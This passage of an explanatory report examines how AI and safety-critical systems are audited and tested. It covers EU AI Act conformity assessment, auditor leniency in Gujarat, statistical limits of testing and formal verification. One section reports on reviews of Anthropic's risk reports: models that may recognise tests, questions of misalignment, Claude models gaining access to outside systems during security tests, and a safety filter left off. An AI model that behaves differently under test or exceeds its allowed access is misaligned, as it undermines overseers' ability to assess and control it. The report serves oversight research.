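A provider of a system that is not high-risk, such as the shop's refund agent, could also adopt EN 18286, but would get less from it. Naderi and colleagues estimate that about 47% of its clauses can be assessed for such a provider as written and another 37% after reinterpretation. The remaining 16%, including the one on monitoring after sale, lose their content because the legal duties behind them don't apply. They write that unless the provider clearly declares what it is measuring itself against, the certified quality "collapses toward an empty statement". BSI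 sells certification, so this admission goes against its commercial interest.

### Conformity assessment under the AI Act

The quality system is one of several requirements for high-risk systems. Article 15 requires a declared accuracy and consistent performance throughout the system's life. Article 12 requires the system to be able to log events automatically, and Article 72 requires the provider to collect and analyse data on its performance in use. An auditor working to EN 18286 can check that the supplier has a monitoring plan and carries it out. But checking whether the miss rate stays below 2% requires the performance data, and the hospital holds most of that data because its radiologists find the missed scans.

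Under Article 43 of the Act as adopted in 2024, providers of most stand-alone high-risk systems, including hiring tools, can carry out the conformity assessment themselves. BSI overstates the law in a slide advertising its testing service, where it claims that every provider or deployer of a high-risk system will need a third-party assessment. Third-party assessment is generally required for products that already needed it, such as many medical devices, so a notified body would probably have to assess the scan model.

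According to Naderi and colleagues, that assessment covers the quality system, the technical documentation, and the models and datasets. The notified body can ask the provider for more evidence or further tests, and must carry out adequate tests itself if the provider's tests don't satisfy it. The Act also gives it access to the trained model and its parameters, but only on a reasoned request and after other reasonable ways of checking have proved insufficient. Because the notified body has to run its own tests only when it doubts the provider's, a model whose documentation looks convincing may reach the hospital without anyone outside the company having run it.

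These requirements start to apply in December 2027, and for the scan model probably in August 2028. Providers who follow a harmonised standard are legally presumed to meet the requirements it covers, but only after the European Commission has cited the standard in the EU's Official Journal. On 21 July 2026, Naderi and colleagues listed EN 18286 as neither published nor cited. CEN-CENELEC has since announced its publication in *EN 18286 in the Spotlight*, without mentioning a citation. Until the standard is cited, a certificate under EN 18286 carries no presumption of conformity. After citation, the presumption would cover the quality system, and the supplier would still have to show separately that the model is as accurate as the supplier declared.

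### How often auditors missed violations in Gujarat

The clearest measurement of how often auditors miss violations comes from factories in the Indian state of Gujarat. Since 1996, plants there with a high potential for pollution have had to submit a yearly environmental audit. A private audit firm visits for about a day in each of three seasons, measures pollutants in the wastewater and chimney gas, and reports to the state regulator. The plant chose and paid the firm.

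The audit system had good safeguards on paper. Auditors needed relevant degrees and had to renew their certification every two years. A team could audit at most 15 plants a year, a firm could audit the same plant for at most three years in a row, and the regulator could strike off auditors who filed false reports. However, Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues (2013) found in *Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* that plants paid about 24,000 rupees on average for an audit, while a proper one cost roughly 40,000, so some auditors had presumably not taken all the readings they reported.

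With the regulator's help, Duflo and colleagues ran a randomised experiment in 2009 and 2010 on 473 plants in the regions of Ahmedabad and Surat. They left 240 plants under the old rules. Under the new rules, each of the other 233 was randomly assigned an auditor, who received a fixed fee of 45,000 rupees from a central pool. Technical staff from independent engineering colleges then did "back-checks", unannounced visits to repeat a random 20% of the readings, measuring the same pollutants at the same places, usually within a couple of weeks. In the second year, the researchers also tied pay to accuracy. The half of auditors whose readings were closest to the back-checks earned 52,500 rupees per audit, and the least accurate quarter earned 35,000.

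Near the end of the second year, the colleges also measured a sample of plants under the old rules, without telling the auditors in advance. The limit for particulate matter, the soot and dust in chimney gas, was 150 milligrams per cubic metre. Auditors had reported 7% of these plants above the limit, but the colleges found 59% above it. The auditors had therefore missed at least 52 of every 59 violations, or 88%.

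The false readings clustered just below the limit. Auditors reported 73% of the plants as between three-quarters of the limit and the limit, while the back-checks found only 19% in that range. If the plants had been aiming just below the limit, the back-checks would have found the same cluster. Duflo and colleagues conclude that auditors invented readings that would look compliant without attracting attention.

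Across all pollutants, 56% of back-check readings were within the limits, compared with about 85% of the readings auditors reported. Under the new rules, false reports of compliance fell by 23 percentage points, or about 80%. By the same calculation as for particulates, auditors missed at least about 65% of violations under the old rules and at least about 14% under the new ones.

Some auditing firms worked under both sets of rules at the same time and reported more truthfully under the new ones, so better auditors do not explain the change. The experiment can't show which part of the new system mattered most, because every plant in that system got all of it. Reported pollution jumped when auditors began to be paid for accuracy, which suggests that the pay had its own effect, but the researchers did not randomise that step.

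The 7% and 59% come only from the back-checked plants under the old rules, not from all 473 plants, and the researchers gave priority to plants whose auditors also worked under the new rules. About three in ten plants filed no audit in a given year. Auditors also made appointments, so a plant could run its filters properly on the day. Some low readings may therefore have been accurate when the auditor took them but below the plant's usual level.

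More truthful reports led the plants to cut their pollution by 0.21 standard deviations on average, mostly at the dirtiest plants, which had the most to fear from the regulator. But the share of readings within the limits rose by only 2.7 percentage points, which could be due to chance. The regulator learned about many more violations, but most of the plants responsible kept violating the standard. Gujarat officially adopted the reforms in January 2015, according to a later summary by Duflo and colleagues.

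### The breast implants that nobody tested

The Gujarat auditors were supposed to measure pollution directly, whereas the main task of the auditors at Poly Implant Prothèse (PIP), a French maker of breast implants, was to assess the company's quality system. TÜV Rheinland, a German notified body, had certified that system, but PIP filled many of its implants with industrial silicone instead of the approved medical gel.

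A patient sued TÜV Rheinland, the notified body for the implant maker PIP, and the case reached the Court of Justice of the European Union. According to the court's 2017 judgment in *Schmitt v TÜV Rheinland*, TÜV Rheinland made eight visits to PIP between 1998 and 2008, all of them announced. It never examined PIP's business records or ordered an inspection of the implants. The patient argued that delivery notes and invoices would have revealed the wrong silicone. French inspectors uncovered the fraud in 2010.

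The court held that the law at the time gave notified bodies no general duty to arrive unannounced, examine the devices or read the business records. They had to do what was necessary once they had evidence that a device might not comply. The AI Act's rule on testing is much like this one and has the same weakness, because a company that keeps convincing files gives its auditor no such evidence. The EU's 2017 regulation on medical devices now requires unannounced audits at least once every five years, during which the notified body tests samples of the product or samples from the production process.

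The PIP case shows that auditors can visit a company for years without discovering that the product it sells differs from the one assessed. PIP deceived its auditors deliberately, and one fraud can't show how often quality audits miss a bad product. The supplier of a scan model could create a similar mismatch by accident if it had version 3 assessed and then delivered version 4. An auditor could detect that substitution more easily than a change of silicone, by comparing a digital fingerprint of the file running at the hospital with that of the file the testers used.

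### New York City's audits of hiring tools

Since July 2023, New York City's Local Law 144 has allowed employers to assess job applicants with certain automated tools only if an independent auditor has examined each tool's outputs for bias within the past year. Employers must also publish a summary of the audit and tell applicants about the tool.

The auditor calculates the tool's selection rate for each group by sex, race and ethnicity, then divides each rate by that of the group selected most often. If the tool selects 20% of men and 15% of women, the impact ratio for women is 0.15 / 0.20 = 0.75. This ratio is evidence of how the tool behaves, which an audit of a management system need not produce. But the law sets no minimum ratio, so an employer whose tool has a ratio of 0.4 has met the audit requirement once it publishes the number. Other laws against discrimination still apply.

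For *Null Compliance* (Wright, Muenster and colleagues, 2024), 155 student investigators checked 391 employers and found only 18 audit reports and 13 notices to applicants. The other employers may not have broken the law, because it covers only tools that substantially assist or replace a human decision, and employers judge for themselves whether theirs do. Outsiders cannot distinguish an employer that breaks the law from one that has no such tool.

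For *Auditing Work* (2024), Groves, Metcalf and colleagues interviewed 16 people who worked with the law or studied it. They found that auditors had great difficulty getting data from employers and from the companies that make the tools, and that people disagreed about who counts as a proper auditor. In 2025, the New York State Comptroller audited the city's enforcement of the law. The city agency had reviewed 32 companies and found one case of non-compliance. The Comptroller's staff reviewed the same companies and found at least 17 possible cases.

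None of this shows whether the published ratios were right. To check, someone would have to obtain the applicants' data and recalculate the ratios, just as the engineering colleges in Gujarat repeated the auditors' readings.

### What carries over to AI

A supplier that chooses and pays its own assessor has the same reason to prefer a lenient one as a factory that hires its own auditor, and an assessor who hopes to be hired again has a reason to be lenient. If an assessment of the scan model costs less than paying radiologists to read a few hundred scans, the assessor has probably relied on somebody else's readings. If many suppliers declare miss rates just under their limits, those suppliers are good candidates for an independent test.

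The size of the effect does not carry over to other settings. The 80% fall came from a package of measures in one industry, under a regulator that had cut off the utilities of about one plant in ten the year before. Duflo and colleagues warn that the results may not apply to other sectors.

A second team at a chimney uses the same instruments and has its answer within days. The scan model is harder to check, because radiologists would have to read a sample of unflagged scans and might disagree about which are urgent. At the declared limit, the model misses just one or so urgent scans a week, so a random 20% of the week's scans would include a miss only about one week in five.

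On the other hand, an assessor can rerun a frozen model on last Tuesday's scans, but cannot go back and measure what a chimney emitted last Tuesday. This advantage disappears if the supplier hosts the model and replaces it without notice. It is also smaller for language models that can tell a test from real use. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), which assesses the dangers of the company's Claude models, lists among its limitations that such awareness may be more common than the company believes. The test itself has to look like ordinary work to solve that problem, so an unannounced visit is not enough.

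### Outside reviews of a developer's claims about behaviour

Outsiders have reviewed Anthropic's argument in its report on how its models behave. Part of the report covers misalignment, in which a model pursues aims its developer did not intend. Anthropic's claims include that its models are unlikely to have strong covert capabilities, and that they are very unlikely to have severe misalignment that appears in nearly all situations but has gone unnoticed. According to The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off*, the August 2026 report rated the risk of catastrophic harm from misalignment as low, up from very low in February. These claims include no percentage that a tester could compare with a count, so a reviewer has to judge how well the evidence supports them.

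METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, reviewed an Anthropic report on sabotage risk in March, with access to an unredacted version and other material (METR, 2026). In October it reviewed the new misalignment section. In *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) agreed as a best guess that the risk was low. They attributed this mainly to the models' limited capabilities, and less to safeguards or alignment training. They called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and were not confident that its methods would detect a higher risk. Examples that Anthropic had left out of the public version made them think its monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested.

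The two ratings agree, but they rest on different reasons. The disagreement over reasons matters more for the future, because a safety argument that relies on weak capabilities no longer holds when the models improve.

Jurkovic and colleagues worked only from the internal version of Anthropic's report and describe their review as relatively lightweight. They could find weak steps in the argument, but not evidence that the company had overlooked or omitted. Anthropic could have vetoed or redacted the review but did neither, and the reviewers say their conclusions did not change during publication.

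METR had much more access, including extensive non-public data, for its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), published in November. The review covers the risk from AI that automates AI research, for which Anthropic had set itself an early warning threshold. METR agrees that catastrophic risk was low in July, but finds it plausible that the models had already crossed the threshold. An audit of declared bounds should be able to raise this kind of doubt about whether a developer is still within its own limits.

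Readers can't fully check that judgement. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), published the same day, discloses that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative, saying the evidence could help competitors. METR lists the important evidence it could and could not discuss. It adds that much of the redacted material had several plausible interpretations, so another reviewer with the same access might have reached a different conclusion.

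Preparing for a review sometimes reveals incidents that a company's own check missed. After Claude models had gained access to outside systems during security tests, Anthropic searched about 141,000 transcripts and identified three incidents. The search had missed a set of transcripts, according to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026). Staff noticed the missing transcripts in August while preparing material for METR, and found a fourth incident in them. Anthropic then widened the search to about 481 million transcripts and found no other incidents of similar severity.

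Auditors who only read documents are likely to miss a safeguard that has been described but not switched on. The Next Web reports that Anthropic's filters for blocking help with building biological weapons did not run on contractors' conversations between May 2025 and April 2026. Anthropic disclosed this itself in the August report. A few test requests sent through a contractor's account could have revealed the gap much earlier.

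### The audits that Illinois will require

METR reviewed Anthropic's report under an agreement with the company. Illinois will legally require outside audits of large frontier developers, the biggest companies that train the most capable models. The governor signed the law on 6 July 2026, and it takes effect on 1 January 2027, according to Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI*. The first audits are due from 1 January 2028 or 90 days after a developer first qualifies, whichever is later. California and New York have similar laws on frontier AI, but neither requires independent audits, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026).

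Under the law, a developer writes and publishes a framework for assessing and reducing catastrophic risks, and an auditor checks every year whether the developer has complied. Law firms describe the audit's scope differently. DLA Piper (2026) limits it to the section of the law on these frameworks, while Skadden's *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (2026) describes an audit of the Act's obligations and an assessment of the developer's internal controls. Either way, it resembles a management-system audit more than a test of a model. If a developer promises in its framework that no model will go into use before a certain test, the auditor can check the dates. A promise only to take appropriate care leaves little to check, which gives a developer who wants an easy audit a reason to write a vague framework.

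The auditor will see more than the public does. Developers must give the auditor all materials reasonably necessary for the audit, including unredacted versions of what they publish, as Wilson Sonsini explains. The audit report must address whether the developer "substantially complied", which leaves the auditor to decide how large a lapse must be to count. The public gets a high-level summary and a redacted report, according to Greenberg Traurig's *Illinois Enacts Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*.

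McDermott's *Illinois advances frontier AI transparency and audit requirements*, written before the governor signed the bill, notes that the auditor must have no financial interest in the developer apart from the fee, which must not depend on the result. But the developer still hires the auditor every year, as the plants in Gujarat did under the old rules, so a reputation for leniency may still help an auditor get the next contract.

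## What testing can show about the rate of violations

To check whether the scan model misses at most 2% of urgent scans, testers have to run it on urgent scans and count the misses. The lowest miss rate the count can support depends mostly on the number of scans.

### From a clean test to a bound

Suppose the model misses a share p of urgent scans, and its result on one scan has no influence on the next. It gets one urgent scan right with probability 1 − p, and n in a row with probability (1 − p)ⁿ. A tester who sees n correct results can rule out every p for which such a run would be too unlikely, say less likely than α. Since 1 − p is never larger than e⁻ᵖ, the run has a probability of at most e⁻ᵖⁿ, and setting that equal to α gives

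p ≤ −ln(α) / n, with confidence 1 − α.

A test of n scans with no misses supports a miss rate of at most about 3/n at 95% confidence, because −ln(0.05) is 2.996. At 99% confidence, the bound is about 4.6/n.

For a 2% limit, the shortcut 3/n gives 150 scans. The exact formula gives the 149 mentioned earlier, because 0.98¹⁴⁹ is 4.9%. A test can also allow some misses. For one allowed miss, the tester adds the probability of exactly one miss to the probability of none, and increases n until

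(1 − p)ⁿ + n p (1 − p)ⁿ⁻¹ ≤ 0.05

at p = 2%. That takes 236 urgent scans, and two allowed misses take 313.

| Misses allowed | Urgent scans needed | Total scans if 5% are urgent | Chance that a model missing 1% passes | Chance that a model missing 0.5% passes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 149 | 2,980 | 22% | 47% |
| 1 | 236 | 4,720 | 32% | 67% |
| 2 | 313 | 6,260 | 39% | 79% |

The longer tests mainly help the supplier of a good model, because they make the model less likely to fail through bad luck. The hospital takes 1,000 scans a week, so the longest test lasts a little over six weeks, and a radiologist has to read all 6,260 scans to find the urgent ones.

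The hospital has to choose the number of allowed misses before it starts. Suppose it plans for 149 scans, sees one miss, and then extends the test to 236 scans, hoping to see no more. Under that policy, a model that misses exactly 2% has a 7.5% chance of passing.

### Rates too low to test

Showing that the failure probability is below a limit ten times lower takes about ten times as many trials. In their 2000 survey, *Software Reliability and Dependability*, Littlewood and Strigini give 4,600 failure-free trials for 99% confidence in a failure probability of one in 1,000, and 46,000 for one in 10,000. They consider this adequate for many practical systems, including some that shut down nuclear reactors. Rushby's *Software Verification and System Assurance* (2009) also puts the practical limit of such testing at about one in 10,000.

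Some industries require far lower rates. Rushby explains the aviation figure of 10⁻⁹ per flight hour with a fleet of 100 aircraft that each fly 3,000 hours a year for 33 years, or about 10⁷ hours in all. If the aircraft's systems could fail catastrophically in 100 ways, and none of these failures is supposed to happen in the life of the fleet, each has to be rarer than about one in 10⁹ hours.

Butler and Finelli calculated in *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software* (1993) how long it would take to test for very low failure rates. Their example system had a failure probability of 10⁻⁹ over a ten-hour mission, or one failure per 10¹⁰ hours on average. Engineers testing one copy would wait an average of about 1.14 million years for the first failure. With 10,000 copies running at once, they would wait about 114 years. To show with 95% confidence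 that the failure rate is no higher than this, they would have to test for about three times as long without a failure.

A learned model is easy to copy, and it can process archived inputs much faster than they arrived. Butler and Finelli calculated that if a system receives only one input a day and a tester can run each in a tenth of a second, the 1.14 million years shrink to about 16 months. But they point out that the tester also has to check whether each answer is correct. The hospital would run out of scans long before it ran out of computing time. A clean test for a miss rate of 10⁻⁹ needs about three billion urgent scans, which would take more than a million years to collect at 50 a week.

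Letting several systems vote may not achieve very low violation rates, because the systems may fail together. Butler and Finelli consider three programs that each fail once in a million runs, with one run per second. The chance that two programs fail together in a given hour is about 10⁻⁸ if the failures are independent, but could be as high as about 10⁻² if they are not. They cite an experiment by Knight and Leveson in which 27 separately written versions of a program processed a million inputs and failed together far more often than they would have if their failures were independent. Models trained on similar scans are likely to have the same problem, since a disease that is rare in one training set is probably rare in the others.

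Testing also cannot show that an agent will never break a limit. If the shop runs 3,000 test conversations and its agent never tries to refund more than $200, the shop can claim with 95% confidence that the agent would try this in at most 0.1% of conversations. At 10,000 conversations a month, that allows an average of up to ten violations a month.

### What the bound assumes

The formula is valid only if the testers draw the inputs from the operational profile, the trials are independent, the system's version stays the same, and somebody can reliably recognise an error.

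If the testers take all 149 urgent scans from the hospital's new machines and find no misses, the result supports a 2% limit on the miss rate for those machines only. Misses on scans from the old machine can still push the overall rate above 2%. The hospital could draw scans at random from all machines to support a limit on the average rate, or test 149 from each machine to support a limit for each. Choosing difficult scans is a good way to find weaknesses, but the hospital cannot use the miss rate on those scans to estimate how often the model will miss ordinary ones.

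The refund agent's profile may change too quickly to sample. Wording that gets an excessive refund might appear in none of 3,000 test conversations, then in hundreds of real ones after a customer posts it online.

A lack of independence is harder to notice. If the 149 urgent scans come from only 50 patients, and the model always gets either all or none of a patient's scans right, the hospital has run only 50 independent trials. A test with no errors then supports a limit of about 6%, three times the declared one.

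Errors can also come in runs, for instance while a scanner is badly adjusted. Salako and Zhao (2022), in *The Unnecessity of Assuming Statistically Independent Tests in Bayesian Software Reliability Assessments*, describe this with a second parameter, λ, the probability that a failure follows a failure. If λ equals the ordinary failure rate x, the trials are independent. If it is larger, failures cluster, and the probability of n successes in a row is

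(1 − x) × (1 − (1 − λ)x / (1 − x))ⁿ⁻¹.

If a model misses exactly 2% of urgent scans, and half of its misses are followed by another miss, then by this formula it has a 21% chance of passing the 149-scan test instead of 5%. The hospital would need 292 scans without a miss to bring that chance back to 5%.

*Demonstrating Software Reliability using Possibly Correlated Tests* (2022) shows that a long record without failures can eventually reduce a cautious assessor's confidence. In the extreme case of clustering, every result repeats the last one, so a bad system that passes the first test will pass all the rest. If the trials are independent, even a good system will probably fail eventually. An assessor who gave the extreme case a small probability at the start must therefore give it more weight as the run without failures grows. In practice, such a run might mean that the test cases are too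 easy or that the checking procedure overlooks failures.

The requirement for one unchanged version is often the hardest to meet while a product is still improving. Littlewood and Strigini report that the UK nuclear industry treats any changed program as a new one and requires its reliability to be demonstrated from scratch. Developers who want their repairs to count sometimes fit a curve to the times between failures and extrapolate it. *Assessing the Safety and Reliability of Autonomous Vehicles from Road Testing* (Zhao, Robu and colleagues, 2019) fits such curves to 51 months of data from Waymo, a maker of driverless cars, on 528 occasions when a human driver had to take over. The curves were useful for planning road tests, but the paper rejects them as evidence for safety because the latest change might have made the car much worse, and the curve would not show this until the next failure.

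Finally, the count is accurate only if the ground truth is. If the radiologists who check the unflagged scans recognise only 80% of the urgent ones, the testers count only 80% of the misses. A result that seemed to support a 2% limit then supports a limit of about 2.5%, and the hospital needs 186 clean scans instead of 149 to support 2%. The radiologists may recognise even fewer urgent scans if they know that the model did not flag them.

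### What an assessor knows before the test

The probability that a model which passed a test at 95% confidence is good depends on the share of good models among those tested, so it need not be 95%. Suppose good models miss 1% of urgent scans and bad ones miss 3%. In the 149-scan test, 22% of the good models and 1% of the bad ones pass. If half the models that suppliers offer are good, about 5% of those that pass are bad. If only one in ten is good, about 30% of those that pass are bad.

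Bayesian inference takes this background into account. The assessor starts with a probability distribution over possible failure rates, called the prior, and updates it with the test results. But hardly anyone can justify a complete distribution, and when a test produces few or no failures, the answer can depend heavily on details of the prior that the assessor chose for convenience.

Zhao, Salako and colleagues (2020), in *Assessing Safety-Critical Systems from Operational Testing*, use a method called conservative Bayesian inference, which requires the assessor to specify much less. The assessor states the failure rate g that the developers aimed for, the assessor's confidence θ before testing that they achieved it, and the lowest failure rate that any such system could have. Infinitely many prior distributions fit these statements, and the method finds the one that leaves the least confidence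 in the claimed limit p after the test.

For a test without failures, the worst distribution has only two points. It puts the whole probability θ exactly at g, the highest rate that still meets the goal. The remaining 1 − θ goes just above p, where the system breaks the limit but is most likely to get through the test. After n clean trials, the assessor's confidence that the rate is within p is at least

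θ(1 − g)ⁿ / [ θ(1 − g)ⁿ + (1 − θ)(1 − p)ⁿ ].

Suppose the supplier designed the scan model to miss at most 0.5% of urgent scans. An assessor who is 90% confident that the model meets this target needs 50 clean scans to become 95% confident that it meets the 2% limit. An assessor who is 50% confident needs 194, and one who is only 10% confident needs 339. A conservative method can therefore require less or more testing than the ordinary formula, depending on the assessor's initial confidence.

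Zhao and colleagues apply it to the claim that a driverless car causes no more deaths per mile than human drivers, who caused 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles in the US in 2013. The ordinary formula requires 275 million miles without a death. The requirement falls to 69 million miles with 90% prior confidence that the car is a hundred times safer than human drivers, and rises to 476 million with 10% prior confidence.

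The saving largely depends on a clean test. With the scan model, 90% prior confidence and a floor of one miss in 10,000, a single miss raises the requirement from 50 scans to 302, while the ordinary test would need 236. The worst distribution now puts the good models at the floor, where a miss is very unlikely, so a single miss is strong evidence that this model isn't a good one. In the driving example, Zhao and colleagues find that one death raises the requirement for a somewhat stricter limit to 3.9 billion miles, compared with 243 million by the classical method. With this kind of prior knowledge, no amount of clean testing can support a limit stricter than g.

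The argument then depends on whether the assessor can justify θ, since a supplier could otherwise avoid two-thirds of the testing by asserting a θ of 90% without evidence. Zhao and colleagues suggest using simulations, the record of similar systems, and the verification of simple safety mechanisms that do not rely on machine learning. The quality records and audits discussed earlier could also contribute, but nobody has good data for converting them into a probability. Littlewood and Strigini find little or no evidence of how much a good development process improves reliability, and note that good processes sometimes produce very unreliable software. Rushby raises the same difficulty about the guidelines for airborne software, which set 57 objectives for one level of criticality and 65 for the next. By his reading, the higher level corresponds to failures a hundred times rarer, and he asks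 how the eight additional objectives could achieve this.

### Carrying evidence across an update

The same method lets an assessor reuse test results from before a change. Here the assessor also states a confidence φ that the new version is no worse than the old one.

If φ is 100%, the old trials count as trials of the new version. In the driving example, 69 million clean miles with version A would be enough to approve version B without driving it. Zhao and colleagues find that version B needs 19 million miles of its own if φ is 99%, and about 170 million if φ is 80%, which is far more than version A needed with no earlier trials to count.

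The scan model behaves in much the same way. After 50 clean scans with the old version, the new one needs 16 more if φ is 99% and 139 more if φ is 80%. A hospital could ignore the old version and test the new one on just 50 scans only if it were 90% confident that the new version meets the 0.5% goal. In the 80% case it needs more scans because it has only a moderately confident comparison with the old version, not direct knowledge of the new one.

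A very long clean record with the old version can even weaken the case for the new one, because the worst distribution includes the possibility that the old version was almost perfect and the update made it worse. A better old record fits that possibility more closely. Suppliers who update often would therefore gain more from evidence about what a change did, such as results for both versions on the same scans, than from adding to the record of a version they are about to withdraw.

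An assessor also has to use the distribution that is worst for the claim being assessed. *Conservative Software Reliability Assessments Using Collections of Bayesian Inference Problems* (Salako and Muhammad, 2025) derives the worst distribution for the claim that a program will handle its next m tasks without any failure. The hospital might use this claim to find the chance of getting through the next month without a miss. The worst distribution for this claim is generally not the worst for a limit on the miss rate. Zhao and colleagues warn that an assessor who swaps them will get an optimistic result while believing it is cautious.

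### When the log does not record the kind of failure

A log may record that a system failed but not how. *The Impact of Operational-Data Fidelity when Assessing Safety-Critical Autonomous-Vehicle Software* (Salako and Muhammad, 2026) studies a classifier that decides whether a driverless car's planned movement is safe. The classifier can fail by raising a false alarm or by missing a danger. The paper compares assessors who know which kind of failure occurred with assessors who know only the total number of failures.

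Until a failure occurs, all the assessors need the same number of clean trials for 95% confidence, whether or not they distinguish between the two types of failure. Salako and Muhammad then suppose that a single failure follows about 9 × 10¹¹ clean trials. An assessor who knows the failure's type, and is sure that the probability of each type is at least a stated minimum, needs about 10¹³ further clean trials to regain 95% confidence. An assessor who treats all failures alike calculates that about a thousandth as many are needed. If the assessor who knows the type can justify a minimum only for the combined probability of the two types, no amount of further testing restores 95% confidence.

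The result is infinite because the weaker assumption allows a sceptic to believe that a good classifier would occasionally raise a false alarm but never miss a danger. One missed danger then shows that this classifier isn't a good one, and later successes can't change that. An assessor who counts both kinds of failure together never considers this possibility, and so reaches an optimistic conclusion with a method designed to be conservative.

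These are worst cases with illustrative numbers, so a typical coarse log does not necessarily lead to a thousandfold error. But the hospital still has good reason to record misses and false alarms separately, along with the scanner and model version. If the types are already lost, Salako and Muhammad recommend calculating the confidence for every possible combination and using the lowest.

If the classifier makes the car brake and no accident follows, the driving log does not show whether braking was necessary. Someone has to reconstruct what would have happened without braking, usually in a simulation, and Salako and Muhammad do not model errors in that reconstruction. They also restrict their results to periods between significant updates or changes in the operating environment.

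### A proposal for statistical certificates

Because the AI Act sets no figure for accuracy, *Bounding the Black Box* (Levy and Perl, 2026) proposes that a regulator first fix an acceptable failure probability and the range of disturbances a system must tolerate. The developer would then use a statistical tool to show that the system's failure probability stays within the limit. The tool needs only the model's inputs and outputs, so a supplier would not have to reveal the parameters.

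The RoMA tool starts with one input, such as a photograph of a pedestrian, and makes many randomly altered copies. For each copy, it records the model's highest confidence score for any wrong answer. It then checks whether these scores follow a normal distribution and, if they don't, tries to transform them so that they do. It uses the fitted distribution to calculate the probability that a wrong answer's score crosses a set threshold. An extension called gRoMA repeats this for a random sample of correctly classified inputs from one category, averages the results and adds a margin for sampling error.

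RoMA uses the method of the wire-cutting example, with confidence scores in place of lengths, so it can estimate the probability of an error that never occurred in the test. But the estimate depends on the shape of the curve far beyond the data. A normal curve reaches a probability of 10⁻⁹ about six standard deviations from its centre, while a few thousand samples rarely include anything beyond four. Checking the curve against those samples can show that it fits in the middle, but not that it fits in the far tail.

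Levy and Perl report that RoMA's estimates came within 1% of the true probability on small networks for avoiding aircraft collisions, where another method could calculate it exactly. On language models with random typing errors, the scores often failed the check for normality even after the transformation, but the estimates were still close, for example 94.44% against a true 94.61%. That accuracy is very good for a limit of a few per cent but useless for a limit of 10⁻⁹, because the error of 0.17 percentage points is more than a million times the limit.

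When the scores are not normally distributed, Levy and Perl suggest narrowing the range of disturbances until the scores are, or testing every possible disturbance, which is rarely practical. Narrowing the range keeps the mathematics valid, but the certificate may then leave out things users actually do, such as the typing errors that a shop can't stop its customers from making.

Levy and Perl's case study is an automatic emergency brake with a limit of 10⁻⁹ failures per hour of operation. They divide this limit among sun glare, scratches on the lens and sensor noise, weighting each by how often it occurs. The developer would then run gRoMA on images of pedestrians and issue a certificate if the result is within the limit. They call this a proof of concept and report no measured failure rate.

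Even as a plan, the case study has two gaps. It samples only images that the model classifies correctly before they are altered. An automatic braking system that misses 5% of pedestrians in perfect conditions could therefore pass, because the test excludes those pedestrians. The case study also compares a failure probability per image with a limit per hour. At ten images a second, a limit of 10⁻⁹ per hour allows only about 3 × 10⁻¹⁴ per image if a single misclassified image counts as a failure.

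The margin for sampling error causes a more basic problem. Levy and Perl calculate it with Hoeffding's inequality, which limits how far the average of n independent measurements between 0 and 1 is likely to lie from the true average. The probability that the true value exceeds the measured one by t or more is at most e^(−2nt²). Even if every measurement is zero, a limit of 10⁻⁹ at 99% confidence requires

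n = −ln(0.01) / (2 × (10⁻⁹)²) ≈ 2.3 × 10¹⁸

samples. The zero-failure bound requires −ln(0.01) / 10⁻⁹, or about 4.6 × 10⁹. At a thousand images per second, the larger number takes about 73 million years and the smaller one 53 days.

Hoeffding's inequality requires so many samples here because it must hold for every kind of measurement between 0 and 1, including those that vary widely around one half. A count of very rare failures varies much less, so the zero-failure bound requires fewer samples. A developer could use the zero-failure bound by drawing a fresh image for each trial, disturbing it once and recording only whether the model was right, but would still need 4.6 billion independent images with reliable labels. Levy and Perl acknowledge that Hoeffding's inequality is very conservative and that random sampling may miss a narrow range of inputs in which the system fails badly.

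The idea that a regulator should fix the number is useful even without the tool. If a regulator required a miss rate of at most 2% on each type of scanner, at 95% confidence and after every update, the hospital and the supplier would know what to measure. They could test it with 149 urgent scans per scanner type, without assuming anything about the shape of a curve.

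## Proofs and runtime checks that enforce a bound

Tests can support a limit on how often a system breaks a bound, but not the claim that it never will. A proof can support that claim if engineers can write the bound as a formula and the network is small enough for a solver to analyse. Engineers can also enforce some bounds with a simple program outside the model that checks each output before it takes effect.

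### What a solver proves

*The Misery of Mechanistic Interpretability* (2026) gives the usual definition of the problem. For a network Φ, a set X of inputs and a set S of unsafe outputs, a verifier tries to show that

for every x in X, Φ(x) ∉ S.

This is an output bound that permits every output outside S. The set X might contain every distance between 500 and 1,000 metres. That is infinitely many inputs, so the solver has to analyse the network's structure instead of running the network on each one.

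Many of the networks in this field consist of nodes called ReLUs, which compute max(0, z). A ReLU leaves a positive number unchanged and turns a negative one into 0. Consider a tiny invented network whose input x lies between −2 and 3 and whose output is

y = max(0, x) − max(0, x − 1).

Suppose the declared bound is that y, which equals max(0, x) − max(0, x − 1), never exceeds 1. A quick method bounds each node separately. Since max(0, x) lies between 0 and 3, and max(0, x − 1) between 0 and 2, y must lie between −2 and 3. This result is correct but too loose to show whether y can exceed 1. The solver therefore splits the range of x at 0 and 1, where the nodes switch on. When x is below 0, y is 0; when x is between 0 and 1, y equals x; and when x is above 1, y is x − (x − 1), which is 1. These three calculations prove the bound for every input in the range.

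A network with 300 such nodes has up to 2³⁰⁰, or about 2 × 10⁹⁰, combinations of nodes that are on or off. Solvers avoid checking most of these combinations by showing that many nodes cannot switch within the given set of inputs. For large networks, solvers often use methods that are sound but incomplete, which means that everything they prove is true but they may fail to prove some true statements.

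Katz, Barrett and colleagues (2017), in *Reluplex*, proved that the problem is NP-complete for ReLU networks. Anyone can confirm a violation quickly by running the network on the input that causes it. Deciding whether such an input exists is as hard as 3-SAT, a puzzle with a list of conditions like "A or B or not C". The player has to make each letter true or false so that every condition holds. If 1 stands for true and 0 for false, the expression

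1 − max(0, 1 − (a + b + c))

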